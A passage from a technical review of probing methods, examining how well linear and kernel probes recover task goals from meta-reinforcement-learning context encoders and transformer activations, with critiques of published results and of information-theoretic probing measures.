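The reported variation in probe error probably doesn't cover five separately trained encoders. OfflinePEARL's in-distribution return in Cheetah-Vel varies by about 20 points from seed to seed, on a scale where an expert scores 100, but its linear probe error varies by only 0.004, or about 1%. Encoders whose agents performed so differently would be unlikely to give such similar probe errors. Repeated sampling of transitions from one trained encoder would better explain the small variation. In that case, the significance tests show only that one particular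 encoder beats another, and retraining both could reverse the order.

The appendix lists detailed settings for the agent but none for the kernel probe (SVR), so it isn't clear whether anyone tuned the probe or whether its settings suited some encoders better than others.

### Errors beside returns

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues report returns on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They measure returns with context supplied from the logs and with context that the agent gathers itself, which is the realistic case. The table below compares the linear probe errors with returns from self-gathered context. The rank correlations are calculated here from the published averages. A correlation of 1 means that encoders with lower errors always have higher returns, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

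| Environment | Lowest linear error | Highest return, out of distribution | Rank correlation, out of distribution | Rank correlation, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Vel | CSRO | ER-TRL | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ant-Goal | ER-TRL | ER-TRL | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ant-Dir | ER-TRL | ER-TRL | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Humanoid-Dir | ER-TRL | OfflinePEARL | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hopper-Mass | ER-TRL | ER-TRL | 0.9 | 0.3 |
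| Hopper-Friction | FOCAL | ER-TRL | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Walker-Mass | UNICORN | ER-TRL | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Walker-Friction | ER-TRL | ER-TRL | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average correlation is about 0.4 in both columns, so lower errors tend to go with higher returns, but only loosely. Five encoders are very few for a rank correlation, and many of the differences in return are smaller than the variation between seeds. Some of the correlation comes from OfflinePEARL, which is last on both measures in five environments. Without it, the out-of-distribution average falls to 0.3.

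Methods with similar probe errors can earn very different returns, as they do on Walker-Mass. ER-TRL's out-of-distribution return there is 65, compared with 38 for UNICORN, although UNICORN has the slightly lower linear error. The kernel probe favours ER-TRL, but only by 0.252 to 0.266, which seems a small difference to produce 27 points of return. Robustness to the collecting policy's behaviour doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap is almost as large when the logs supply the context (62 against 40). Perhaps ER-TRL's vectors are easier for a policy to learn from, or contain useful information other than the mass.

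The drop in return when agents gather their own context instead of being given it tests ER-TRL's purpose more directly. In Ant-Dir, out of distribution, ER-TRL loses 27 points, while FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN lose between 43 and 46, which is good evidence for ER-TRL. But in Ant-Goal, ER-TRL loses 30 points and the other three lose between 26 and 35, so a smaller drop can't explain its higher return there.

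### Return earned without the goal

In Humanoid-Dir, OfflinePEARL's error is 1.3596 ± 0.0000 with both probes, which is what happens when an encoder outputs the same vector for every input. Neither probe can then do better than predicting a constant, and the error of that prediction is the standard deviation of the test labels. Ten directions drawn from each of the two ranges would typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 1.36 is plausible. The distance loss in the other four methods directly penalises this kind of collapse, but nothing in OfflinePEARL's training does.

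Yet OfflinePEARL has the highest out-of-distribution return in Humanoid-Dir with self-gathered context, at 59.4 compared with 53.4 for ER-TRL. With five seeds, that lead is less than two standard errors, so OfflinePEARL may not really be better. But its agent apparently has no information about the direction and still does about as well as the best agent that has some.

OfflinePEARL's returns support the idea that its encoder has collapsed. If z never changes, returns shouldn't depend on who collects the context. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues also tested a third arrangement, in which the agent acts at random for a while before inferring the task. In Humanoid-Dir, OfflinePEARL's out-of-distribution returns are 61.3 with supplied context, 59.4 with self-gathered context and 61.1 with random exploration first. ER-TRL's are 59.9, 53.4 and 51.1, in the same order.

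The most likely explanation is that much of the return in Humanoid-Dir doesn't depend on the direction. The standard simulated humanoid receives a fixed bonus at every step for staying upright, and Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues do not mention removing it. If they kept it, an agent that stays upright could score well whichever way it moves. Having wrong information about the goal may also be worse than having no information. On in-distribution tasks, ER-TRL beats OfflinePEARL by 4 points when the logs supply the context, but trails it by 6 when the agents gather their own.

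Ant-Dir is a useful comparison because not knowing the goal hurts returns there. OfflinePEARL's kernel error is 1.356, almost the same as in Humanoid-Dir, where the directions come from the same ranges. Its returns again hardly depend on who collects the context, but they are about 29 in distribution and −20 out of distribution. An ant that always walked straight ahead would produce this pattern. In-distribution targets are within 90° of straight ahead, so it would average 2/π, or 64%, of the progress of an ant walking towards the target at the same speed. Out-of-distribution targets are between 90° and 135° to either side, so it would move away from them, averaging −37%. At a little under half the expert's speed, that gives returns of roughly 30 and −18. The agent therefore seems to earn its positive in-distribution return without inferring anything about the goal.

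OfflinePEARL's linear error of 1.628 in Ant-Dir is misleading. It is 0.27 higher than the kernel probe's error, and its ± of 0.545 is far larger than any other in the table. Least squares is unstable on nearly identical vectors, which probably ruined some of the fits. Comparing 1.628 with ER-TRL's 0.455 therefore exaggerates the gap. The kernel probe gives a fairer comparison, 1.356 against 0.442, which is still a very large difference.

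### Good returns despite a high error

The Ant-Goal results are harder to explain. OfflinePEARL has the highest linear probe error, but it also has the highest out-of-distribution return, at 82, when the context comes from the logs. ER-TRL's 79 is too close to rank the two, but FOCAL scores only 61 despite a clearly lower probe error. When the agents gather their own context, OfflinePEARL's return falls to 20, the lowest of the five.

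A plausible cause this time is that the probe apparently read single-transition vectors, while the policy receives an average over a context of 256 transitions. If the reward depends on the distance to the goal, a single transition shows at most how far away the goal is, not its direction, but an average over many transitions may locate it well. A constant vector can't be the cause here, because the return depends heavily on the context.

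*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same group, describes a common assumption that the encoder can identify the task from one transition, which would rule this out. But the paper's formal condition requires only that different tasks differ in some transition, so two tasks can satisfy it even if many of their transitions are identical. In an example from the paper, a robot finger spins an object. While the finger isn't touching the object, its actions don't affect the reward, so those transitions reveal less about the target speed. An encoder that processes the transitions as a sequence did better on this task than one that averages them.

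Averaging explains why OfflinePEARL could do well with supplied context, but not why it collapses when it gathers its own. The behaviour of the logged ants can explain both. They head for their goals, so the average position in a log points towards the goal even if the encoder ignores the reward. An agent that gathers its own context heads for its first guess at the goal, so its average position reflects that guess. The results with random exploration fit this account. Exploring first raises FOCAL's out-of-distribution return from 29 to 48 and ER-TRL's from 49 to 67, but OfflinePEARL's only from 20 to 24. If OfflinePEARL's encoder inferred the goal from rewards and just lacked varied experience, it should have gained about as much as the others.

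The probe is an imperfect test of ER-TRL. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues do not state which policy collected the 1,000 transitions per task. If they came from the logs, as seems likely, an encoder could get a low error by recognising the patterns in the collecting policy's behaviour that ER-TRL is supposed to remove. Each probe also gives an encoder a single error, which cannot predict how the return changes with the way the context was collected. In Ant-Goal, ER-TRL's out-of-distribution return is 79, 49 or 67 with the same encoder, depending on how the context was collected.

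Two further regressions would have tested the claim more directly. The first would predict the goal from contexts the agent gathered itself, and the second would predict from z which stage of the expert's training a transition came from. If the encoding does not depend on which policy collected the data, the first prediction should be accurate and the second inaccurate.

### Other recent studies

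Regression on true goals still seems to be rare in meta-reinforcement learning. The follow-up, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, comes closest. It trains the encoder together with a model that predicts several steps ahead, and replaces RMSE with two standard sets of scores for how well a vector's coordinates match the true task parameters. Two of those scores, for which higher is better, resemble a goal-regression probe. Informativeness measures how well a fitted model predicts the parameters from the vector, and explicitness measures how well a simple model, usually a linear one, predicts them.

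The follow-up reports these scores for three robots whose body length and target speed both vary. Its full method, which adds a loss that separates tasks, scores highest on informativeness for the cheetah (0.89) and the finger (0.82) and ties for highest for the walker (0.84). It also scores highest on explicitness for all three, at 0.87 or 0.88. These results come from six seeds and include 95% confidence intervals, so they are better evidence about the training methods than the ER-TRL probe errors are.

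Informativeness is about as loosely related to returns as before. For the walker, the encoder trained only to predict the next state and reward has an informativeness of 0.38, one trained to predict several steps in raw states has 0.46, and FOCAL has 0.83. The first two have higher in-distribution returns, 914 and 917, compared with 875 for FOCAL. The intervals overlap, so the less informative encoders may not be better, but there is no sign that they are worse. For the finger, the encoder with the lowest informativeness (0.57) also has the lowest return.

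The follow-up also tests the vector z without predicting the label. It trains a network to predict the next state, in a learned encoding, given the true task, and compares its predictions with those of a model that receives z instead. The difference measures the error from having to infer the task. In most environments, this error was larger than the error from the learned state encoding or from the prediction network itself. By this measure, task inference was the main weakness even of an encoder with good informativeness scores.

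Other studies from 2026 evaluate their encoders with plots or returns. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contexts that the agent gathered itself, a condition missing from the ER-TRL probe, but judges the vectors by their clusters in t-SNE plots. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the vectors for a simple point robot, coloured by the angle of the goal. Training on logs alone gives vectors that lie apart from the embeddings of written task descriptions. Aligning the two puts both on a ring, and further training makes the ring less noisy. A linear probe for the sine and cosine of the angle would quantify how well the vectors encode it. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*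 (2026) compares its method with ER-TRL and other baselines by their success rates on robot-arm tasks.

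## What have probes found about goals in language models and other sequence models?

The agents described so far have an encoder that outputs a task representation, and this output is the vector to probe. Language models have no such encoder. Most are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or, in an agent, observations and actions) through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If the model infers a task from the sequence, the information must be somewhere in these vectors, also called activations, but the architecture doesn't determine which ones. A 20-layer model reading a 500-token prompt produces 10,000 of these vectors, one per token at each layer, so each probe result is specific to a layer and token.

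The goal labels for sequence models are often categories rather than numbers, such as which of four places an agent is heading for. Averaging two categories is meaningless, so the probe becomes a classifier. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. Its usual score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, and its baseline is always guessing the most common class, which replaces the constant baseline used in regression. Regression still suits labels that are distances or vectors of numbers.

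### In-context linear regression

The clearest case is in-context linear regression, because the hidden task is a vector of numbers. For each sequence, the experimenter draws a random weight vector w and shows the transformer pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, sometimes with added noise. The transformer then has to predict y for a new x. Like the cheetah's target speed, w changes from task to task and never appears in the input. But here the best estimate of w has an exact formula, the same least-squares or ridge formula used to fit a linear probe, applied to the pairs in the context.

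In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) looked for w inside transformers trained on such problems. They used the least-squares estimate from the examples shown so far as the label, rather than the true w. With two examples in four dimensions, many weight vectors fit equally well, so no model could recover the true one, and a probe for it would fail even if the model had learned the task well. They fitted a separate probe for each number of examples. Each probe took a learned weighted average of the activations at all positions and passed it to either a linear model or a two-layer network.

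The two-layer network recovered the estimate better than the linear model, so the encoding seemed to be nonlinear. The probes also recovered Xᵀy, an intermediate product in the formula for w. Xᵀy became predictable around layer 7 and w around layer 12, the order in which one would calculate them using the formula. For comparison, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which every weight was always 1, so there was nothing to infer. Probes recovered Xᵀy significantly less well from these transformers. The comparison is less useful for w, because after four examples the least-squares answer for these sequences is always the same, so a constant predicts it perfectly.

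Some recent work doesn't need a probe because the model outputs its estimate of w directly. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains a transformer to output w instead of the next y, a task called in-context weight prediction. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies the same task in a one-layer model whose reasoning steps correspond to steps of an optimisation algorithm. Because these models are trained to output w, these results don't show whether a model trained only to predict y would estimate w on its own.

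Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, come closer to an answer. They trained 16-layer transformers to predict y in six dimensions, at first with only three different weight vectors. For each of the three tasks k, they averaged the activations over many long sequences and subtracted the overall average, which gave a task vector θₖ. Partway through a sequence, the activation h was approximately

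h ≈ μ + Σ βₖ θₖ + ν,

where μ is the overall average, ν depends on the current token, and the coefficients βₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The coefficients closely followed the Bayesian posterior, the correct probability of each task given the examples so far. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with coefficients of their own choosing, the transformer's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, and the RMSE from that mixture fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

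A linear probe for w would do very well on this transformer. The three task vectors form a triangle, and a linear function can take any three values at the corners of a triangle. Between the corners, the probe would predict Σ βₖ wₖ, the probability-weighted average of the three known weight vectors, which is the best possible guess. But the transformer would represent only which of three familiar tasks it was given, and the probe would score just as well if those tasks had nothing in common.

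In a second experiment, three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. With enough rare tasks, the transformer also handled weight vectors absent from training. Its activations on these new tasks were almost at right angles to the plane of the three common task vectors. Removing that plane from the activations erased 84% of the benefit of context on the common tasks and none on new ones. Yan and colleagues then searched outside the plane for directions that mattered for rare tasks. Removing those directions erased 85% of the benefit on new tasks and 3% on common ones, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions they found linearly encode statistics of the context, which here means the ridge estimate of w. This transformer therefore forms something like a general estimate of w, but a probe fitted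 only to the common tasks could easily miss it.

A model can also solve a task without a vector that represents it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. When trained on few different chains, the transformer built a vector that represented the chain and used it in later layers. When trained on many, it found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicted the next symbol from what had followed them. This method needs only the transition probabilities from the current symbol, so there may be no single place where a probe could find the probabilities for the whole chain.

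*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies in-context learning without learned representations. It gives the whole context, as one long vector, to kernel regression with a fixed similarity function, the same kind of model as a kernel probe. As the training set grew, the regression first learned a rule that worked for new weight vectors. A theory that agreed with experiments on up to 50,000 contexts predicts that, with still more data, it drifts towards memorising the training tasks. A kernel probe with access to enough of the context could therefore infer w on its own, whether or not the transformer had done so.

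Ordinary language models show signs of the same geometry. Yan and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements by one of three invented characters, followed by a cue for another statement. They expressed the activation at the cue as a mixture of three vectors, one for each character. Each character's coefficient was 1/3 with no statements, and the correct character's coefficient was 0.95 after 128 statements. There is no exact posterior to compare these coefficients with, and they did not test whether changing the mixture changes what the model writes.

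### Subgoals that never appear in the data

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), the hidden variable is another agent's goal. The agent moves around a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, and has to visit colours in a set order. The colours form four fixed pairs, each pair is a subgoal, and each of the 16 training tasks is a chain of three subgoals. A planner produced the shortest routes, and a six-layer transformer learned to imitate them by predicting the next action. The transformer's input included the grid and the agent's position at each step, but not the task, the reward or the current subgoal.

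Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the transformer and trained a linear classifier at each depth, from the input to the sixth layer, to predict the current subgoal from the activation at a single time step. Averaged over ten separately trained transformers, accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the layers. Within a sequence, the classifier gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent's movements revealed where it was going.

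Much of the rise from 30% to 50% could come from a record of what the agent has already done, rather than from information about its current movements. All four subgoals occur equally often in the training tasks, so a fixed guess would be right about 25% of the time. But each subgoal has only two possible successors, so a classifier given only the last completed subgoal would be right 25% of the time on the first subgoal and 50% on the other two, or about 42% overall if all three take equally long. On the other hand, the average includes the steps just after a switch, when the agent has barely moved towards its new subgoal, so even an ideal observer would fall well short of 100%.

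Training transformers for more than 100,000 steps made the subgoal harder to decode accurately from layers close to the output. This is likely because the last layer only has to produce the next move, and several subgoals may require the same move. Probing only the last layer of the finished model would therefore have underestimated how much subgoal information the model contained.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could control the transformer through its subgoals. For each subgoal, they trained a linear controller, a matrix U that changes the activation e to e + Ue at one layer, and left the transformer frozen. When they switched the controllers on in the right order for a new task, the transformer completed a chain of six subgoals with a high success rate, although it had trained only on chains of three and none of the steps from one subgoal to the next had occurred in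 training.

The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal could still be decoded from later layers. Their success is good evidence that the transformer learned reusable ways of reaching each subgoal. But the controllers are separate from the probes, so their success doesn't show that the transformer relies on the directions the probes found.

### A language model on a text grid

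*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a much larger model on a task whose goal is shown in the input. The model is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It is given square grids written as text, with one token per cell and 7 to 15 cells per side. Symbols mark the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The model has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time after some written reasoning.

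Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 23 from three formatting tokens that come after the grid, just before the model starts to reason, and from the three equivalent tokens after its reasoning. Finding the goal at its own token would be unsurprising because the prompt contains it. Probing the later tokens tests whether information about the grid has reached the point where the model is about to reason or answer. Their main results use layer 15 before reasoning.

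A 15×15 grid has 225 cells, too many for one simple label, so the probe classifies one cell at a time. It takes the activation and a cell's (x, y) coordinates and predicts one of five classes: agent, goal, wall, open, or padding for positions beyond the edge of a smaller grid. Running it on every cell produces a map of the grid, which Arghal and colleagues call a cognitive map.

A two-layer network classified about 70% of cells correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on 11×11 grids, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the probe's design could produce this gap by itself. A linear classifier adds separate contributions from the activation and the cell's coordinates. Moving one cell to the right therefore multiplies the odds of "goal" against "open" by the same factor in every grid, whatever the activation contains.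 Even if two entries of the activation were the goal's row and column, this linear probe could not place the goal at (3, 4) in one grid and at (8, 2) in another. Predicting the row and column directly from the activation would be a fairer linear test.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the probe finds the goal, because the goal takes up a single cell. Recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels as goals, and precision is the share of cells labelled as goals that are goals. Recall was between 83% and 99% for the goal, depending on grid size, and between 72% and 100% for the agent's position. Precision was low because the probe also labelled neighbouring cells. A probe that marked a 3×3 block around every goal would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 11%.

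Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's own map is coarse, and note that it contains little detail about walls. But some of the imprecision probably comes from the probe's training data, in which they repeated the rare classes until each was as common as the largest. This trains the probe as if goal cells were as common as open ones. Probes for a single grid size had higher precision and, on the larger grids, much lower recall, so the balance between precision and recall does depend on how the probe is trained.

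Choosing only the cell with the highest goal probability avoids most of this problem. The chosen cell matched the true goal less often as the grids grew, but its average distance from the goal, in rows plus columns, stayed below 2 even on 15×15 grids. Always guessing the centre would give an average distance of about 6.5 if goals are spread evenly over the 13×13 interior. The activations therefore contain the goal's approximate location. The probe could already decode this location at layer 7, and did so more precisely at layer 15 but less precisely at layer 23. The subgoal study found a similar decline in late layers.

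### Before and after reasoning

After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and recall and precision for the goal also fell. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the grid to choosing the next move. A second probe, which predicts the model's next ten moves all at once, supports this. Its accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after it (random guessing would give 25%), but the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions for the first five moves or more. The model may still have access to the goal despite the lower map score, because a transformer can still use the activations at the grid's own tokens.

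The paper's appendix again uses regression, with the number of steps on the shortest path from the agent to the goal as the label. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the error) and R².

| Probe | Activations | Mean absolute error, steps | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Two-layer network | after reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear | before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
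| Linear | after reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's representation of the distance more accurate. Both of the linear probe's scores support this, but the two-layer network's R² fell even though its error improved. The linear probe's R² is also no worse than the network's, which fits the suspicion that the large gap on the map came from how the probe handled coordinates.

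A probe could also get a good part of an R² of 0.4 from grid size alone, without any information about where the goal is, because larger grids have longer paths. In open grids of the five sizes used, with the agent and goal placed at random, grid size would give an R² of about 0.27. The actual grids contain obstacles, so the true figure will differ.

### Comparing the model's moves with the decoded map

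A model that makes a wrong move may be ignoring its goal, or it may be heading for the wrong place because it misrepresents where the goal is. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map at each step and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% across conditions. They infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

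However, the true grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the true grid for 7×7 grids and 61% for 15×15 grids. In those cases, the error was probably in the probe, not the model. Some moves would also match the decoded map by chance, since there are only four moves and two are often equally good. A useful control would be to shift the true goal by a random amount, similar in size to the probe's errors, and count how many of the model's wrong moves are optimal on the shifted map.

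Arghal and colleagues attribute the decoded map's lower score to the fact that it places the agent and the goal in one cell each, while the probe's output is spread over several cells. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But if a move counts as optimal when it is optimal for any candidate, adding candidates can never lower the score, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model plans under uncertainty.

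### Patching the activations

The most direct test in the study is activation patching, which replaces activations instead of reading them. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the model had chosen correctly on both grids and no move was optimal on both, so a successful patch should change the move.

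They patched four places: all the grid's tokens, only the cells that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

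Patching a single layer may have failed because the model could still draw on the original grid in the unpatched layers. A more serious problem for the probe is that patching did not work at the tokens just before the reasoning, even with all layers patched, although these tokens gave the best maps. The model may have taken the goal's location from the grid itself as it reasoned, in which case the decoded map had little influence on the move.

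## Does a good score come from the learned representation, the probe or the data?

Arghal and colleagues gave their model grids that already showed the goal, so a probe could find the goal in the activations even if the model had inferred nothing. Context encoders raise the same problem because their input is a sample of transitions, which often determine the goal. A probe may then score well because the encoder has learned to extract the goal, because the probe itself extracted it, or because the data already revealed it.

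### An encoder can't add information

Like a later layer of an image network, a vector z can't hold more information about the goal than the context c from which the encoder computed it:

I(v*; z) ≤ I(v*; c),

where I is mutual information. The two sides are equal if the encoder is invertible. Multiplying the context by a random invertible matrix scrambles it but loses nothing, so a probe with unlimited flexibility and unlimited data would do as well on the scrambled version as on the original. It would never do better on any learned representation than on the raw context.

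The cheetah task shows that data can contain full information about the target speed in a form that is hard for a limited probe to use. Suppose target speeds v* are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the policy that collects the context ignores the target and runs at speeds spread evenly over the same range. Each transition contains a speed v and a reward r = −|v − v*|. Two transitions at different speeds determine v* exactly, so an unlimited probe on the raw context has zero error.

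A linear probe on the same numbers has an R² of 0, however many transitions it is trained on. Reflecting every speed and target about 1.5, so that 1.3 becomes 1.7, leaves the rewards unchanged and produces an equally likely case. Any given reward therefore occurs with high targets as often as with low ones, so rewards have zero covariance with the target. Speeds do too, because they are assumed to be unrelated to it. A linear probe can't beat a constant prediction when none of its inputs covary with the target.

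### Using the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to compute that property from it.

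The bound carries over to goal regression. For a probe with a given RMSE on new data,

I(y; z) ≥ h(y) − ½ log₂(2πe · RMSE²),

where h(y) is the entropy of the labels, which is 0 for targets spread evenly between 1 and 2. An RMSE of 0.1 then guarantees about 1.3 bits of information about the target, and each halving of the RMSE adds one bit.

Pimentel and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence. BERT, a language model from Google, almost certainly gives every sentence its own set of vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would tell us about the language and nothing about BERT. They therefore report a difference, which they call the gain:

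G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the label, R is the representation and c(R) is a reduced version of it. Their reduced version keeps only which word it is and discards the rest of the sentence.

For labelling parts of speech, BERT showed an information gain over fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the labels. For labelling grammatical relations between words, the largest gain was about 12%. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true gain, because even the best of 50 neural-network probes missed some of the information when trained on finite data.

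The argument applies less strictly to a context encoder than to BERT. An encoder that compresses 256 transitions into 20 numbers can lose information about the goal, and one that outputs a constant vector loses all of it. The best available probe can detect these losses. But encoders are trained to make the goal easy to decode, and the probe can't distinguish an encoder that does this from one that scrambles the context without losing information.

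### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors. Given an input x, a predictor f outputs a probability distribution f[x] over labels. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average surprise that any member can achieve,

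H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)],

and the usable information is the reduction that comes from seeing X instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only predictors that output a Gaussian with a linear mean and a fixed variance of ½, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the label. A linear probe's R² is therefore this usable information divided by the label's variance, which makes its maximum 1.

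Processing can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is almost useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. In the cheetah example, the raw context has no linearly usable information about the target, and an encoder that outputs v* creates the maximum possible amount.

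It doesn't take much of an encoder to do this. Take each speed minus 1.5, multiply it by the reward, and average the products over a long context. Writing t for v* − 1.5, the average works out as

t/4 − t³/3,

which is so close to a straight line over this range that a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.99. A linear probe can therefore go from total failure to near-perfection because of one fixed multiplication, without any learning.

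### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the effort needed to reach a good score. Imagine that Alice has both the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With K classes and a first batch of t₁ labels, the total is

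L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | probe trained on all earlier batches).

A label takes few bits to encode if the probe gave it a high probability, so the total description length is small when the probe learns the rule from few examples. Two representations with the same final accuracy can have quite different description lengths.

Voita and Titov compared probes on ELMo, an older language model, with probes on a copy that had random weights above its word vectors. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer was 97.8% accurate with the trained model and 95.7% accurate with the random one. The difference in description length, measured with an online code, was larger: 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one, or 53% more. Description length was also steadier across random seeds. Changing the seed could reverse which of ELMo's two upper layers had the more accurate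 probe, but not which had the shorter code.

The online code could handle a numerical goal if the probe predicted a normal distribution and Alice sent each label rounded to a fixed precision. Each new batch should contain tasks that Bob hasn't seen. Otherwise the code will be short for any representation that puts each task in its own cluster, because a few labels per cluster would be enough to predict the rest.

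### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn labels unrelated to what the representation encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this capacity with control tasks. For parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb. No model could have learned these tags in advance, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

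A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore poor evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

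Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. With the neural-network probe, ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 97.0% and a selectivity of 8.8, while an untrained network applied to ELMo's word vectors had an accuracy of 97.1% and a selectivity of 1.6. The higher selectivity means that the probe could rely less on recognising individual words when it was given the second layer. It therefore probably used something that ELMo had learned, even though the accuracies alone suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

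In goal regression, the task takes the place of the word. The experimenter shuffles the goal labels among the tasks, giving all contexts from a task the same wrong label, and refits the probe. Shuffling is better than drawing new labels because it leaves the constant baseline unchanged. If the probe's RMSE is 0.10 with the true goals and 0.11 with shuffled ones, it could have scored nearly as well by recognising tasks and memorising their labels. If the RMSE with shuffled goals is close to the constant baseline, memorisation can't explain the score with the true goals.

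With only ten tasks, a single shuffle of the labels can resemble the true order by chance, because the correlation between shuffled and true labels has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33. Averaging over many shuffles fixes this. The control is informative only when the probe is trained and tested on the same tasks. Random labels on new tasks are unpredictable, so every probe will fail.

Critics disagree about what low selectivity means. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for being able to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. Its probe, which uses the language model itself to make the prediction, reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the probe added little capacity of its own. The control score therefore depends on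 the model as well as the probe.

This second objection is serious for goal probes. FOCAL and its successors train encoders to put each task in a separate cluster, which makes shuffled labels easy to learn. An encoder that separated tasks well would therefore have low selectivity even if it also arranged the clusters perfectly by goal. It is better to use the control score as a caution about what memorisation alone could achieve than to subtract it from the encoder's score.

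Description length avoids some of this difficulty. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores the surrounding sentence, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one also depends on the sentence. But their other method, the variational code, took 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, so the real tags were easier to learn.

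### Raw inputs and untrained encoders

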